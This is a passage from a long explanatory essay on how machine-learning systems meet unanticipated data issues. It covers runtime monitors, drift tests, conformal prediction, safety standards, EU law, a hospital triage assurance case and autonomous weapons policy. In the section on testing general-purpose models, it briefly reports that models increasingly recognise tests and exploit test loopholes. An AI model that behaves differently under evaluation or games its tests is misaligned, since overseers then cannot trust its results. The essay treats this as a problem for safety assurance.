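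*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) looks for groups of errors that share a feature and describes each group in words. In a test on 1,235 groups that the researchers already knew about, it identified 36%, which was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed nearly two thirds of the groups even though the errors were in the data.

### Searching beyond the available data

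These automated methods search a collection that developers already have. Lakkaraju and colleagues could find white dogs because they had removed white dogs from the training pictures but not from the pictures they searched. In practice, both sets often have the same gaps, so a team could check every infrared image it owns without finding the radiator error.

The search also needs features that distinguish the errors from other cases. If a medical model fails on patients who take a certain drug, but the records don't list drugs, the method can't group those patients together. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a guided search would then do no better than a random one.

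People can bring in cases from outside the collection, as the workers in *Beat the Machine* did by searching the web. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, a program first learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident decisions, and workers then look for exceptions to a rule. The rule gives them a starting point, but they still have to know or discover an exception.

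Software can also generate new test cases. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022), Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal used one model to generate labelled pictures from text and tested an image classifier on them. They grouped the pictures it got wrong, used a captioning model to describe each group, and generated more pictures from the descriptions to check whether the errors recurred. This can find errors on kinds of pictures that nobody has collected. However, the image generator was itself trained on existing pictures, so its output may not resemble what an unusual sensor will record.

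### How a runtime monitor works

Since no search is likely to find every issue, developers can also monitor the data during use. A typical monitor scores how unusual an input is and triggers a response if the score exceeds a threshold.

One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average of the training data:

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

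Here $z$ is the input's list of features, $\mu$ is the average list in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For example, a car might measure air and road temperatures, each with a standard deviation of 10°C and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. If both are 10°C above average, the distance is about 1.0. If the air is 10°C above average and the road is 10°C below, the distance is about 4.5, because that combination is unusual even though neither temperature is unusual by itself.

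Distance from the average works poorly when normal data form separate clusters, such as day and night scenes, because a very strange input could lie between them, close to the overall average. Density-based scores avoid this by checking how many training examples are near the input. Another approach trains a network to compress and reconstruct normal inputs, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the input is unusual.

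The simplest score is the model's confidence in its answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of these methods, cites a comparison of several scores calculated from a classifier's outputs. No score was best for every model and data set, but confidence was the best overall.

The monitor's threshold sets the balance between missed issues and false alarms. A team might set it so that 5% of normal inputs trigger an alarm. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate in advance. The team can measure the false-alarm rate with normal data alone, but to measure the detection rate it needs abnormal inputs that somebody has to choose.

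### Detectors that depend on known outliers

Developers can also use abnormal inputs in training. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, distinguish methods that adjust a model's confidence afterwards from those that train it to have low confidence on outliers. An example of the second kind is *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2019), which for classifiers minimises

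$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(h(x),y)\big]+w\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[L_u(h(x'))\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty on normal examples. The second covers a collection of outliers $x'$, and $L_u$ is smallest when the model gives every possible answer the same probability. The weight $w$ sets how much the outliers matter. In experiments, training with the second term also improved detection of outliers from data sets not used in training.

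But the improvement doesn't extend to every outlier. Hodge and colleagues warn that detectors can do well on outliers that developers know about and badly on new ones, and that test results depend heavily on which outliers the testers choose. Detectors also have more trouble with outliers that resemble normal data. A detector for road scenes might easily flag a picture of a kitchen but miss an unfamiliar type of scooter, even though the scooter matters much more for driving.

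Models with broad training can help detect outliers. Hodge and colleagues cite an experiment in which CLIP, given the names of the outlier categories but no example pictures, detected outliers close to the normal data with over 90% accuracy. The researchers had to supply those names, so the result doesn't apply to an object nobody has thought to name.

Developers can also generate the outliers. In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) develops ways to do this, including one that uses an image generator. Developers then don't need to list the outliers by hand, but their choice of method still determines which outliers the detector learns from.

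A detector can also fail because of the features it uses. The National Academies report notes that novelty detection works only if a new object's features differ from those of known objects. If an infrared classifier describes objects only by height and warmth, a cluster of radiators might have the same description as a group of people, and any distance or density score based on those features would then be normal.

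*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this criticism. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate the two, and an airplane can share some of those features, so the classifier might confidently label it a cat. The classifier can also have low confidence about a blurry picture of a dog, even though a dog is not a new kind of object. These cases are a good reason not to treat low confidence as a test for novelty, though low confidence can still be a useful sign that the answer may be wrong.

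In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed a monitor for a self-parking car. They started with hazards such as hitting a pedestrian, identified conditions that could cause them, and set measurable ranges for each condition. The worst category of fog, for example, is visibility below 60 metres. During use, the monitor combines measurements of light, rain, fog and other conditions with evidence about the model and its data to calculate a confidence score.

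This monitor could lower its confidence in heavy fog even if the images looked normal to the detector. The researchers also use simulated drives to correct the ranges. But a mirrored garage wall isn't among the listed conditions, so it wouldn't lower the part of the score that depends on the surroundings.

### What a detector can learn from normal data

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that in several settings, including some where normal and abnormal inputs overlap, no method trained only on normal data can come close to the best possible detector for every kind of abnormal data.

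For example, suppose normal temperature readings in two factories are spread evenly between 0 and 100 degrees, and half of all readings in use are abnormal. The abnormal readings come from a faulty sensor, which produces values between 90 and 100 in the first factory and above 200 in the second. The best rule for the first factory rejects everything above 90 and misclassifies 5% of all readings. The best rule for the second rejects everything above 100 and makes no errors.

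If the engineers used the second rule in the first factory, it would miss every abnormal reading and misclassify half of all readings. In the second factory, where perfect accuracy is possible, the first rule would misclassify about 5% of readings. Normal readings are the same in both factories, so a method that learns only from them provides no basis for choosing between the rules.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under some conditions, for instance when normal and abnormal inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the class of detectors is rich enough. The theorems therefore allow for useful detectors, but they imply that no detector can be close to optimal for every possible issue unless developers can assume something about how abnormal data differ from normal data.

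### Testing batches for drift

Some changes are too small to see in a single input. Suppose an aging camera's pictures become darker by 0.2 standard deviations. Any one picture still looks normal, but the average of 1,000 independent pictures has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the change is more than six times the standard error and easy to detect.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared ways of testing batches for such changes. Images contain too many numbers to compare directly, so most of the methods first reduce each image to a shorter list. The best method overall used the probabilities that a trained classifier assigned to each category. It then ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers, on each category's probabilities. With ten categories, the method would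 report a change only if at least one test gave a p-value below 0.005, rather than 0.05, because running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm.

Testing for differences between datasets doesn't require a list of possible faults, but it can also detect harmless differences. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the tests found a difference between the standard training and test sets, apparently caused partly by how people had written the digit 6. Models trained on one set still do very well on the other.

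Collecting data for a batch test also takes time, and the test can miss a serious problem that affects few inputs. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring over several time scales. A warehouse robot must detect a lighting failure at once, while a farm robot must track slow changes as plants grow.

No test of inputs alone can detect a change in which answers are correct, which Hodge and colleagues call a concept shift. For example, if doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, patients' records can look the same while some of the model's answers become wrong.

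### Predicting accuracy on faulty data

A drift test can show that data have changed, but developers usually want to know whether accuracy has fallen. Measuring accuracy directly requires the correct answers, which may arrive months later or never. Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2020) addressed this problem in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data*.

The researchers first wrote programs to introduce typical errors, such as missing values, into copies of labelled data. They ran a classifier on each damaged copy and recorded its accuracy and the distribution of its output probabilities. They then trained a second model to predict the accuracy from that distribution. In use, this model needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can detect a drop in accuracy without the correct answers.

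The researchers also tested the monitor on errors they had not specified in training. It still predicted accuracy reliably in most cases and did better than several alternatives. This suggests that a monitor can detect some unanticipated issues, because different errors can have similar effects on a classifier's outputs. For example, if missing values and a unit mistake both make a classifier unusually uncertain, training the monitor on the first can help it detect the second.

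This method won't detect an error that leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. Suppose a faulty database attaches each patient's record to the next patient's name. Each record still looks normal, and the classifier produces the same set of answers as before, but they are assigned to the wrong people. If this method, an OOD detector or a drift test used only the records and the answers, it would not detect the error. A check that names and record numbers match would, but somebody would have to think of adding it.

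### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with good test results can be hard to use if abnormal inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is abnormal, and the detector catches 95% of abnormal inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones. Only about 1 in 530 alarms would then come from an abnormal input.

| Out of 1 million inputs | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 95 |
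| Normal | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 1 in 527. A car that checks 30 images a second would have about 1.5 false alarms every second. Yet the detector would look excellent by the AUC, a measure that research papers often report. Its AUC is 0.99 if the scores of normal and abnormal inputs follow bell curves of equal width. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare abnormal inputs are, so it doesn't show that most alarms would be false.

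For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 1 normal input in 10,500 while still catching 95% of abnormal ones. Developers can raise the share of real alarms by requiring two in a row. If the two checks are independent and the issue lasts long enough for both, about 1 double alarm in 29 is real. But consecutive images are usually very similar, so an odd shadow that causes one false alarm will often cause the next one too.

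A team that raises the threshold will miss more real issues. But if it leaves the threshold unchanged, people may stop paying attention to the alerts, as engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study reported about data checks.

### Conformal prediction

A system can give a set of possible answers instead of deciding whether an input is abnormal. The National Academies report describes conformal prediction, which produces sets that contain the correct answer with a chosen probability. A clear picture of a squirrel might get one label, while a confusing picture might get several.

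To build such sets, developers score labelled calibration examples that were not used in training by how poorly the model's output fits the correct answer. With 999 examples and a target of 95%, they find the 950th smallest score. For a new input, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than that. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 examples is equally likely, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance that it is among the lowest 950 is at least 95%.

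This guarantee holds for any model, though a bad model produces large sets. But it depends on exchangeability, which an unanticipated data issue can break. If all the calibration pictures come from clear days, the guarantee doesn't apply on a foggy one. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to some changes in the inputs, but developers need to know or estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

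Like Ben-David and colleagues' error bound, the guarantee is only an average, so a system can meet its 95% target and still fail on every abnormal input if such inputs are rare. A large set can be a useful reason to ask a person for help, but a small set doesn't prove that the input is normal.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm reduces harm only if the system or a person then does something better than carrying on. Hodge and colleagues stress that an unusual input isn't necessarily dangerous, and a system may handle it correctly. They also point out that different issues can require different responses. A car might slow down to get a better view of a blurred road sign, but a closer look won't help if the training data included no signs of that type.

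The usual responses to a detected problem are to refuse to answer, hand control to a person or switch to a simpler fallback. Each can cause harm. Refusing to judge a medical image can delay treatment, as it did for some patients in the Thai clinics. A car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash. Handing control to a driver who needs seven seconds to take over is risky because a car at 30 metres per second covers 210 metres in that time.

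Whether a response is worthwhile depends on what share of alarms are real. In the earlier example, 1 alarm in 527 is real. If an unnecessary emergency stop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash, and stopping for a real issue always prevents a crash, then stopping for all 527 alarms would cause 526/100,000 = 0.0053 crashes on average. If ignoring a real issue has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, ignoring all the alarms would cause 0.001 crashes on average. Stopping every time would cause about five times as many crashes as having no monitor.

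A milder response could still make sense, because recording the input for later review creates almost no immediate risk and slowing down slightly is usually safer than stopping. Developers can therefore set a low threshold for recording, a higher one for slowing down and a very high one for stopping. They still need to estimate the harm from each response, and an estimate for a quiet street may be wrong for a motorway.

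Some recent systems choose a fallback during use instead of following a fixed rule. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses large pre-trained models to help a robot plan a safe way out of an unfamiliar situation. It treats a plan as safe if the plan avoids known kinds of failure. Planning during use makes the response more flexible, but a plan could still lead to an unknown kind of failure.

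The fallback also has to work while the data issue is present. If two speed sensors disagree, a monitor can detect the fault without determining which reading to use. A car that pulls over when its camera is blocked needs another way to find the edge of the road.

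## Assurance: standards, laws and safety arguments

Somebody has to decide whether a system is safe enough to use, even if it has passed its tests and has a monitor and a fallback. In safety-critical industries, engineers usually base that decision on an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence for an anticipated data issue can be a test of that issue, but the argument also has to show that issues nobody anticipated will be rare enough or do little enough harm.

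### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by insufficiencies in a function's specification or performance (ISO, 2022). A car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag has a SOTIF problem even if every part works as designed. A stuck speed sensor is a broken part, which another standard, ISO 26262, mainly covers.

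ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1: a pedestrian on a crosswalk, whom the car detects | Area 2: low sun behind a traffic light, which the car sometimes misreads |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4: a strange vehicle that the car happens to avoid | Area 3: a strange vehicle that the car doesn't avoid |

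*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, describes a two-part argument for release. Developers show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown, unsafe ones. For the first part, they look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that can start a chain of events leading to harm. They then improve the design, exclude the condition from the operational design domain (ODD), or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

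For the second part, developers first try to shrink Area 3. dSPACE, a company that sells vehicle-testing tools, describes using simulation and scenario-based tests to find unknown unsafe scenarios. Finding a scenario moves it to Area 2, and a successful repair moves it to Area 1. This reduces the risk but doesn't show how much is left, which may be nearly all of it if the surprises have a heavy tail. The standard therefore has a separate clause on evaluating the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, followed by clauses on approving release and observing the system in operation (ISO, 2022, table of contents).

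### From an acceptable risk to a test target

Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examines how the standard requires or suggests evaluating the risk with numbers. The terms involved include an acceptance criterion (how much harm is tolerable), exposure, controllability, severity and a validation target (what the tests have to achieve). One common way to connect them is

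$$R_{max}=\frac{A}{P_E\,P_C\,P_S}$$

Here $A$ is the highest acceptable rate of serious harm and $R_{max}$ is the highest acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour. $P_E$ is the chance that the behaviour puts anyone in danger, $P_C$ the chance that those people then can't avoid an accident, and $P_S$ the chance that the accident causes serious harm.

Suppose the behaviour is needless hard braking on a motorway, and the criterion is at most one serious injury per 100 million hours. If another car is close behind 10% of the time, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases, and 10% of the resulting collisions cause a serious injury, then one in 1,000 instances of needless braking leads to a serious injury. The cars can therefore brake needlessly at most once per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without needless braking would show with 95% confidence that they meet this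 limit, and a hundred cars driving around the clock could complete them in about four months. Testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million hours without a serious injury.

This method suits unanticipated issues in one respect, because testers count every needless stop, whatever triggered it, and nobody has to list the triggers first. But the three probabilities are averages, and an unanticipated trigger can change them. For example, low sun that makes the car brake may also dazzle the driver behind. If that driver fails to stop half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the acceptable rate for such stops is five times lower, and the test would have to last 1.5 million hours.

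### UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS

Three other guides specify what evidence an assurance case should contain. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a US standard for autonomous products written mainly by Koopman. It requires developers to write a complete assurance case and have it independently assessed. Its long lists of hazards and common mistakes prompt developers to consider problems they might have missed. It doesn't prescribe test methods or set an acceptable level of risk.

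UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show part of the safety argument is wrong. For example, developers might assume in the argument that the car loses track of a pedestrian for more than a second at most once per 10,000 hours. They can count such losses in the fleet's logs. If the rate is higher, the assumption is false, even if nobody was hurt and nobody yet knows the cause.

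ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI component, analyse how it could fail to meet them, and assemble an assurance argument. They must also treat each data set as an engineered product, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. In the example of the early electric scooters, someone would therefore be responsible for noticing that the data were out of date.

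In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method with six stages: defining the model's role in the wider system, writing its safety requirements, managing the data, and training, verifying and deploying the model. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. Developers have to justify their claim that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but they can judge completeness only against the features they have listed. For example, if they haven't listed radiators as a feature, a set of infrared images can contain none and still cover every listed combination of distance, weather and time of day.

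AMLAS's requirement for separate verification data is more useful here. People independent of the developers gather these data and try to make the model fail, much as researchers test models on corruptions held out of training. Developers can't list the problems they haven't thought of, so this independence probably matters more than the amount of data.

Of the three guides, AMLAS gives the most detail on the model, ISO/PAS 8800 explains how the model and its data fit into a vehicle's safety process, and UL 4600 covers the whole product, including its use. Developers could follow all three and still have no numerical estimate of the risk from problems they didn't anticipate.

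### The EU's robustness duty

The EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for listed sensitive uses and safety components of regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. It lists redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this resilience. It also requires measures against attacks such as tampering with training data.

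None of this is limited to issues the developers anticipated. However, "as resilient as possible" isn't a measurable level, so what it requires in practice will depend largely on the technical standards that accompany the law. Article 9's separate duty to manage risks starts with known or reasonably foreseeable ones. Providers must then evaluate other risks that emerge from the data they collect after release. An unanticipated issue can therefore come under this duty once it has caused trouble.

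The law also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and within 10 days if someone has died. For AI in medical devices, the existing device rules govern most such reports. An authority that receives the same report from six hospitals can recognise a pattern in a fault that each hospital may have seen only once and considered bad luck. But people can report only what they notice, so the missing inputs in Google's app store would have produced no incident report.

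These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, July 2026). The listed uses include triaging emergency patients. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### Gaps in the engineering

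The National Academies study gives a reason ordinary safety engineering has trouble with machine learning. Engineers normally write down what a component must do and check the component against that specification, but training data specify a machine-learning component. A gap in the data is therefore a gap in the specification, and there may be no other document that reveals it. The study's main finding is that using such components safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering.

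The study defines reliability as good performance under expected conditions, robustness as good performance under slightly abnormal ones, and resilience as the ability to keep working or recover under unexpected ones. Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied reliability and have recently turned to robustness, while resilience is "largely unaddressed". Most evaluations also test a model by itself. Testing the Thai eye-screening model that way would have missed the problems that arose in the clinics. According to the study, there are hardly any methods for testing the whole system where people use it.

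Mathematical proofs can't yet provide the missing assurance. The study describes neural network verification methods as orders of magnitude away from handling models as large as current perception systems, since researchers test these methods mostly on small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Simple sets of pixel changes also often fail to describe real shifts such as a change in the weather. One proposed solution is to train a generative model on how weather alters images, then verify the network against those changes. The proof would hold only under the assumptions built into the generative model.

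The study concludes that designers struggle to anticipate how new things will enter a system's surroundings, which makes it hard to collect data for training a detector. One of its open questions is whether training on massive collections of unrelated images would reduce the risk from novelty. Li and colleagues' results on LAION-C suggest that such training helps with strange distortions, but those images still showed familiar objects, so the results don't settle what a model will do with an object that has no category, such as the first scooter.

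### Tests of general-purpose models before release

A general-purpose language model has no ODD as narrow as a taxi's, because users can give it almost any task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance in pre-release tests doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. The experts also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests.

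This is worse than ordinary distribution shift. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, repeating the test won't help, because even 10,000 trials without a failure would be evidence only of how it behaves in trials. Testers could make the trials harder to recognise, but they would need evidence that they had succeeded. The experts recommend several layers of safeguards, so that safety doesn't depend on one test or filter. A hospital or bank that uses such a model can also write an assurance case for its own application, where it can limit the tasks, the data and the actions the model can take.

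### An assurance case for hospital triage

A hypothetical example shows how an assurance case could deal with data issues that nobody has listed. Suppose an emergency department sees 200 patients a day, and 20 of them need treatment within minutes. Nurses mistakenly send 5% of these urgent patients, or one a day, to the ordinary queue. The hospital wants a model that uses symptoms and vital signs to catch these mistakes.

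| Part of the case | Content | Contribution for unanticipated issues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Urgent patients are no more likely to end up in the ordinary queue than before, and false alarms don't seriously delay anyone | Applies whatever the cause |
| Conditions of use | Adults at this hospital only. The nurse records an assessment before seeing the model's, and the model can only raise a patient's priority | Carries the main burden, by limiting the harm from a wrong score |
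| Evidence on anticipated issues | Tests with missing blood pressure, late records and mistyped ages | Very little |
| Evidence on held-out issues | An independent team tests the model on another hospital's data and on faults the developers haven't seen | Some: bad results would disprove broad tolerance |
| Monitor | Software compares each day's inputs with the training data and counts the patients whose priority the model raises | Catches issues that change either one |
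| Fallback | After 20 raised priorities in a day, the model switches off and the nurses' assessments stand | Limits the harm from false alarms |
| Limited first release | Six weeks with the scores hidden from staff, then three months in use, including part of the winter | Exposes the system to real conditions with few patients at risk |
| Triggers for withdrawal | Three automatic shutdowns in a month, more than 45 urgent patients in 600 rated too low by nurses, or any serious harm linked to the model | Limits how long a problem can last |

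Suppose a software update swaps two columns, so that the model receives each patient's pulse as the oxygen level. A healthy patient with a pulse of 80 and an oxygen level of 98% then seems to have an oxygen level of 80%, which would be an emergency. On a normal day, the model raises the priority of about ten patients, and nine of these are false alarms. With the columns swapped, it raises the priority of nearly every patient until it reaches 20 and switches off, even if nobody anticipated that columns could be swapped.

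Now suppose the data feed freezes and gives every patient the same normal readings. The model doesn't raise anyone's priority, so the nurses' assessments stand and about one urgent patient a day goes to the ordinary queue, as happened before the hospital had the model. The monitor can detect the fault because the daily count has dropped from ten to zero, but the patients' safety doesn't depend on detecting it.

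The weak point is the nurses, who may become less careful if they come to trust the model. A frozen feed would then leave patients worse off than before. The nurses therefore record their assessments first, and doctors later review which patients were actually urgent. Over 30 days there are about 600 urgent patients, so at the old error rate the nurses would rate about 30 of them too low. Chance alone would rarely push that number above 45, so a higher count would be a good reason to withdraw the model, even if it were working well.

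The safeguard also limits the model's benefits, because a model that can only raise priorities saves staff no time and can help at most about one patient a day. If the hospital also let it lower priorities, a data issue could directly delay an urgent patient. To show that the model wrongly delays no more than 1 in 1,000 urgent patients, the hospital would need 3,000 urgent patients without such an error, which would take 150 days.

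Limiting the first release reduces the number of people an issue can harm before anyone discovers it. If an issue harms 1 patient in 2,000 and takes 30 days to discover, it harms about 3 patients at this hospital but 300 if a hundred similar hospitals use the model. A limited release doesn't help with an issue that first occurs after the wider release, such as a new disease. Each new hospital should also begin with hidden scores, since the right settings can differ greatly between hospitals, as they did for Epic's sepsis model.

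### US rules for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that select and attack targets with varying amounts of human involvement. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test them realistically until there is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

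One requirement works somewhat like the hospital's limit on raised priorities. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. A weapon that stops after ten minutes and never leaves one square kilometre can do limited damage, whatever is wrong with its data, but it could still attack people there whom it mistakes for soldiers.

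The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Officials must also monitor whether changes in the design or the environment require more testing. Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles.

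The directive assigns officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it gives no number for "sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises a similar gap in the requirement that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Neither this version of the directive nor the 2012 version makes clear what level is appropriate.

The policy may soon change. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a replacement by early October. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, lists faster adoption and reliable, robust and controllable AI among the memorandum's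 aims. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

Other recent documents put more weight on speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military's revised targeting doctrine raises the possibility that future wars will require "completely autonomous systems", though a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 on drone defences, which tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The memo also allows interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

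An interim approval can be a sensible way to release a system in stages if it starts with a few units and the military examines every error before extending the approval. Otherwise, its main effect is to put the system into use with less evidence.

### Responsibility for failures nobody could specify

Countries discuss limits on autonomous weapons in a United Nations expert group, which has agreed that people can't transfer accountability to machines. Spazian and colleagues set out what a legal review of such a weapon would have to do before anyone uses it:

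- measure its reliability in the intended tasks and surroundings, and identify what could make it fail
- model how it could fail and what the effects would be
- check that the training and test environments closely match those of use
- judge whether the people involved could anticipate problems or respond to them.

The third task could uncover some unanticipated problems. A reviewer who noticed that every infrared test took place in open country might ask what the sensor would detect in a heated building. But Spazian and colleagues conclude that existing test methods need a significant overhaul before such reviews are possible. If a weapon keeps learning after its review, the findings may need regular revision.

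Holland Michel's argument about responsibility leads to a paradox. If the tests and the review gave a military no specific reason to expect a certain data issue, it had no duty to prepare for that issue, and nobody could reasonably blame it for being unprepared. The soldiers who trusted the sensor that mistook radiators for people might therefore not be responsible for the deaths. Yet all autonomous systems fail at some point, so the military knew that some harm would probably occur. That knowledge might itself be grounds for holding it responsible.

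One way to assign responsibility for a weapon's failure is to judge the decisions people made under uncertainty: whether they tested widely, limited where and for how long the weapon was used, kept a way to stop it, and withdrew it after the first unexplained error. People can be responsible for those decisions without having foreseen the specific problem that caused the failure. Holding militaries responsible only for problems they knew about would give them a reason not to look too hard for others. If they were instead responsible for every failure because some failure was certain, careful testing would do nothing to reduce their responsibility, and the same reasoning would apply to any complex weapon.

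This leaves the question of who made them. Spazian and colleagues note that responsibility for preventing unintended effects doesn't necessarily rest with one person or organisation, and that many important decisions come long before an attack. Speaking to Popular Science, Holland Michel asked how anyone could establish accountability for failure points that existing tests couldn't have found. There may be no good way to do so for the individual soldier, but the case is different for a commander who orders the weapon into a city that its tests didn't cover.

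### Whether the residual risk can be bounded

One side in this dispute holds that restricting a system to narrow conditions and releasing it gradually keeps the residual risk manageable. ISO 21448 relies on this idea, and Waymo's record supports it on the streets where the company operates. UNIDIR's findings also partly support it. Spazian and colleagues consider weapons with limited autonomy potentially feasible and lawful for specific tasks and conditions, but they doubt this for weapons that carry out every step of a mission alone. They also mention the argument that using a weapon could be morally obligatory if it reduces overall harm.

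Others argue that for some uses nobody can establish a good enough limit on the risk. Colijn and Podar (2025), writing for the advocacy group Encode Justice, reject the assumption that testing makes autonomous weapons predictable, because people don't understand or control the inner workings of these systems. That reason alone isn't convincing, because the rule of three works without such understanding. A better reason is that weapons developers often can't test a system under the conditions in which it will be used.

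In war, the enemy chooses many of a weapon's inputs and can change them in response to it, whereas fog doesn't adapt to a self-driving car. To show that a weapon attacks the wrong target in at most 1 in 1,000 engagements, an army would need 3,000 realistic, independent engagements without an error. If the enemy then started to hide vehicles under heated sheets, those trials would no longer represent the conditions of use, and the army would have to start again.

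Gradual release also depends on learning from mistakes. Doctors can review which patients were urgent, and investigators can examine a crashed car and its logs. But after an attack on a building, the army may be unable to reach the site and may never learn who was inside. A weapon could then have a high error rate for months without anyone having the records that would lead to its withdrawal. There's also no reliable count of how often soldiers attack the wrong target, so the weapon can't be compared with soldiers the way Waymo's cars are compared with human drivers.

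GCSP (2026), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy paper on lessons from San Francisco's self-driving cars, uses the cars' unexpected types of crash to build a hazard analysis for AI in weapons. It recommends measures including wider partnerships for testing AI. Sharing such lessons can turn some unanticipated issues into anticipated ones, which is worth doing whichever side is right. But engineers learned of these crashes because they happened in public in a peacetime city.

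These difficulties vary between weapons. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea has few civilians nearby and a supervisor who can switch it off, so a limit on its risk is more plausible than for a drone that targets people in a city. But narrow use isn't always enough. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Its supervisors had the authority to stop it, but they had only seconds to decide and no reliable way to tell that the classification was wrong.
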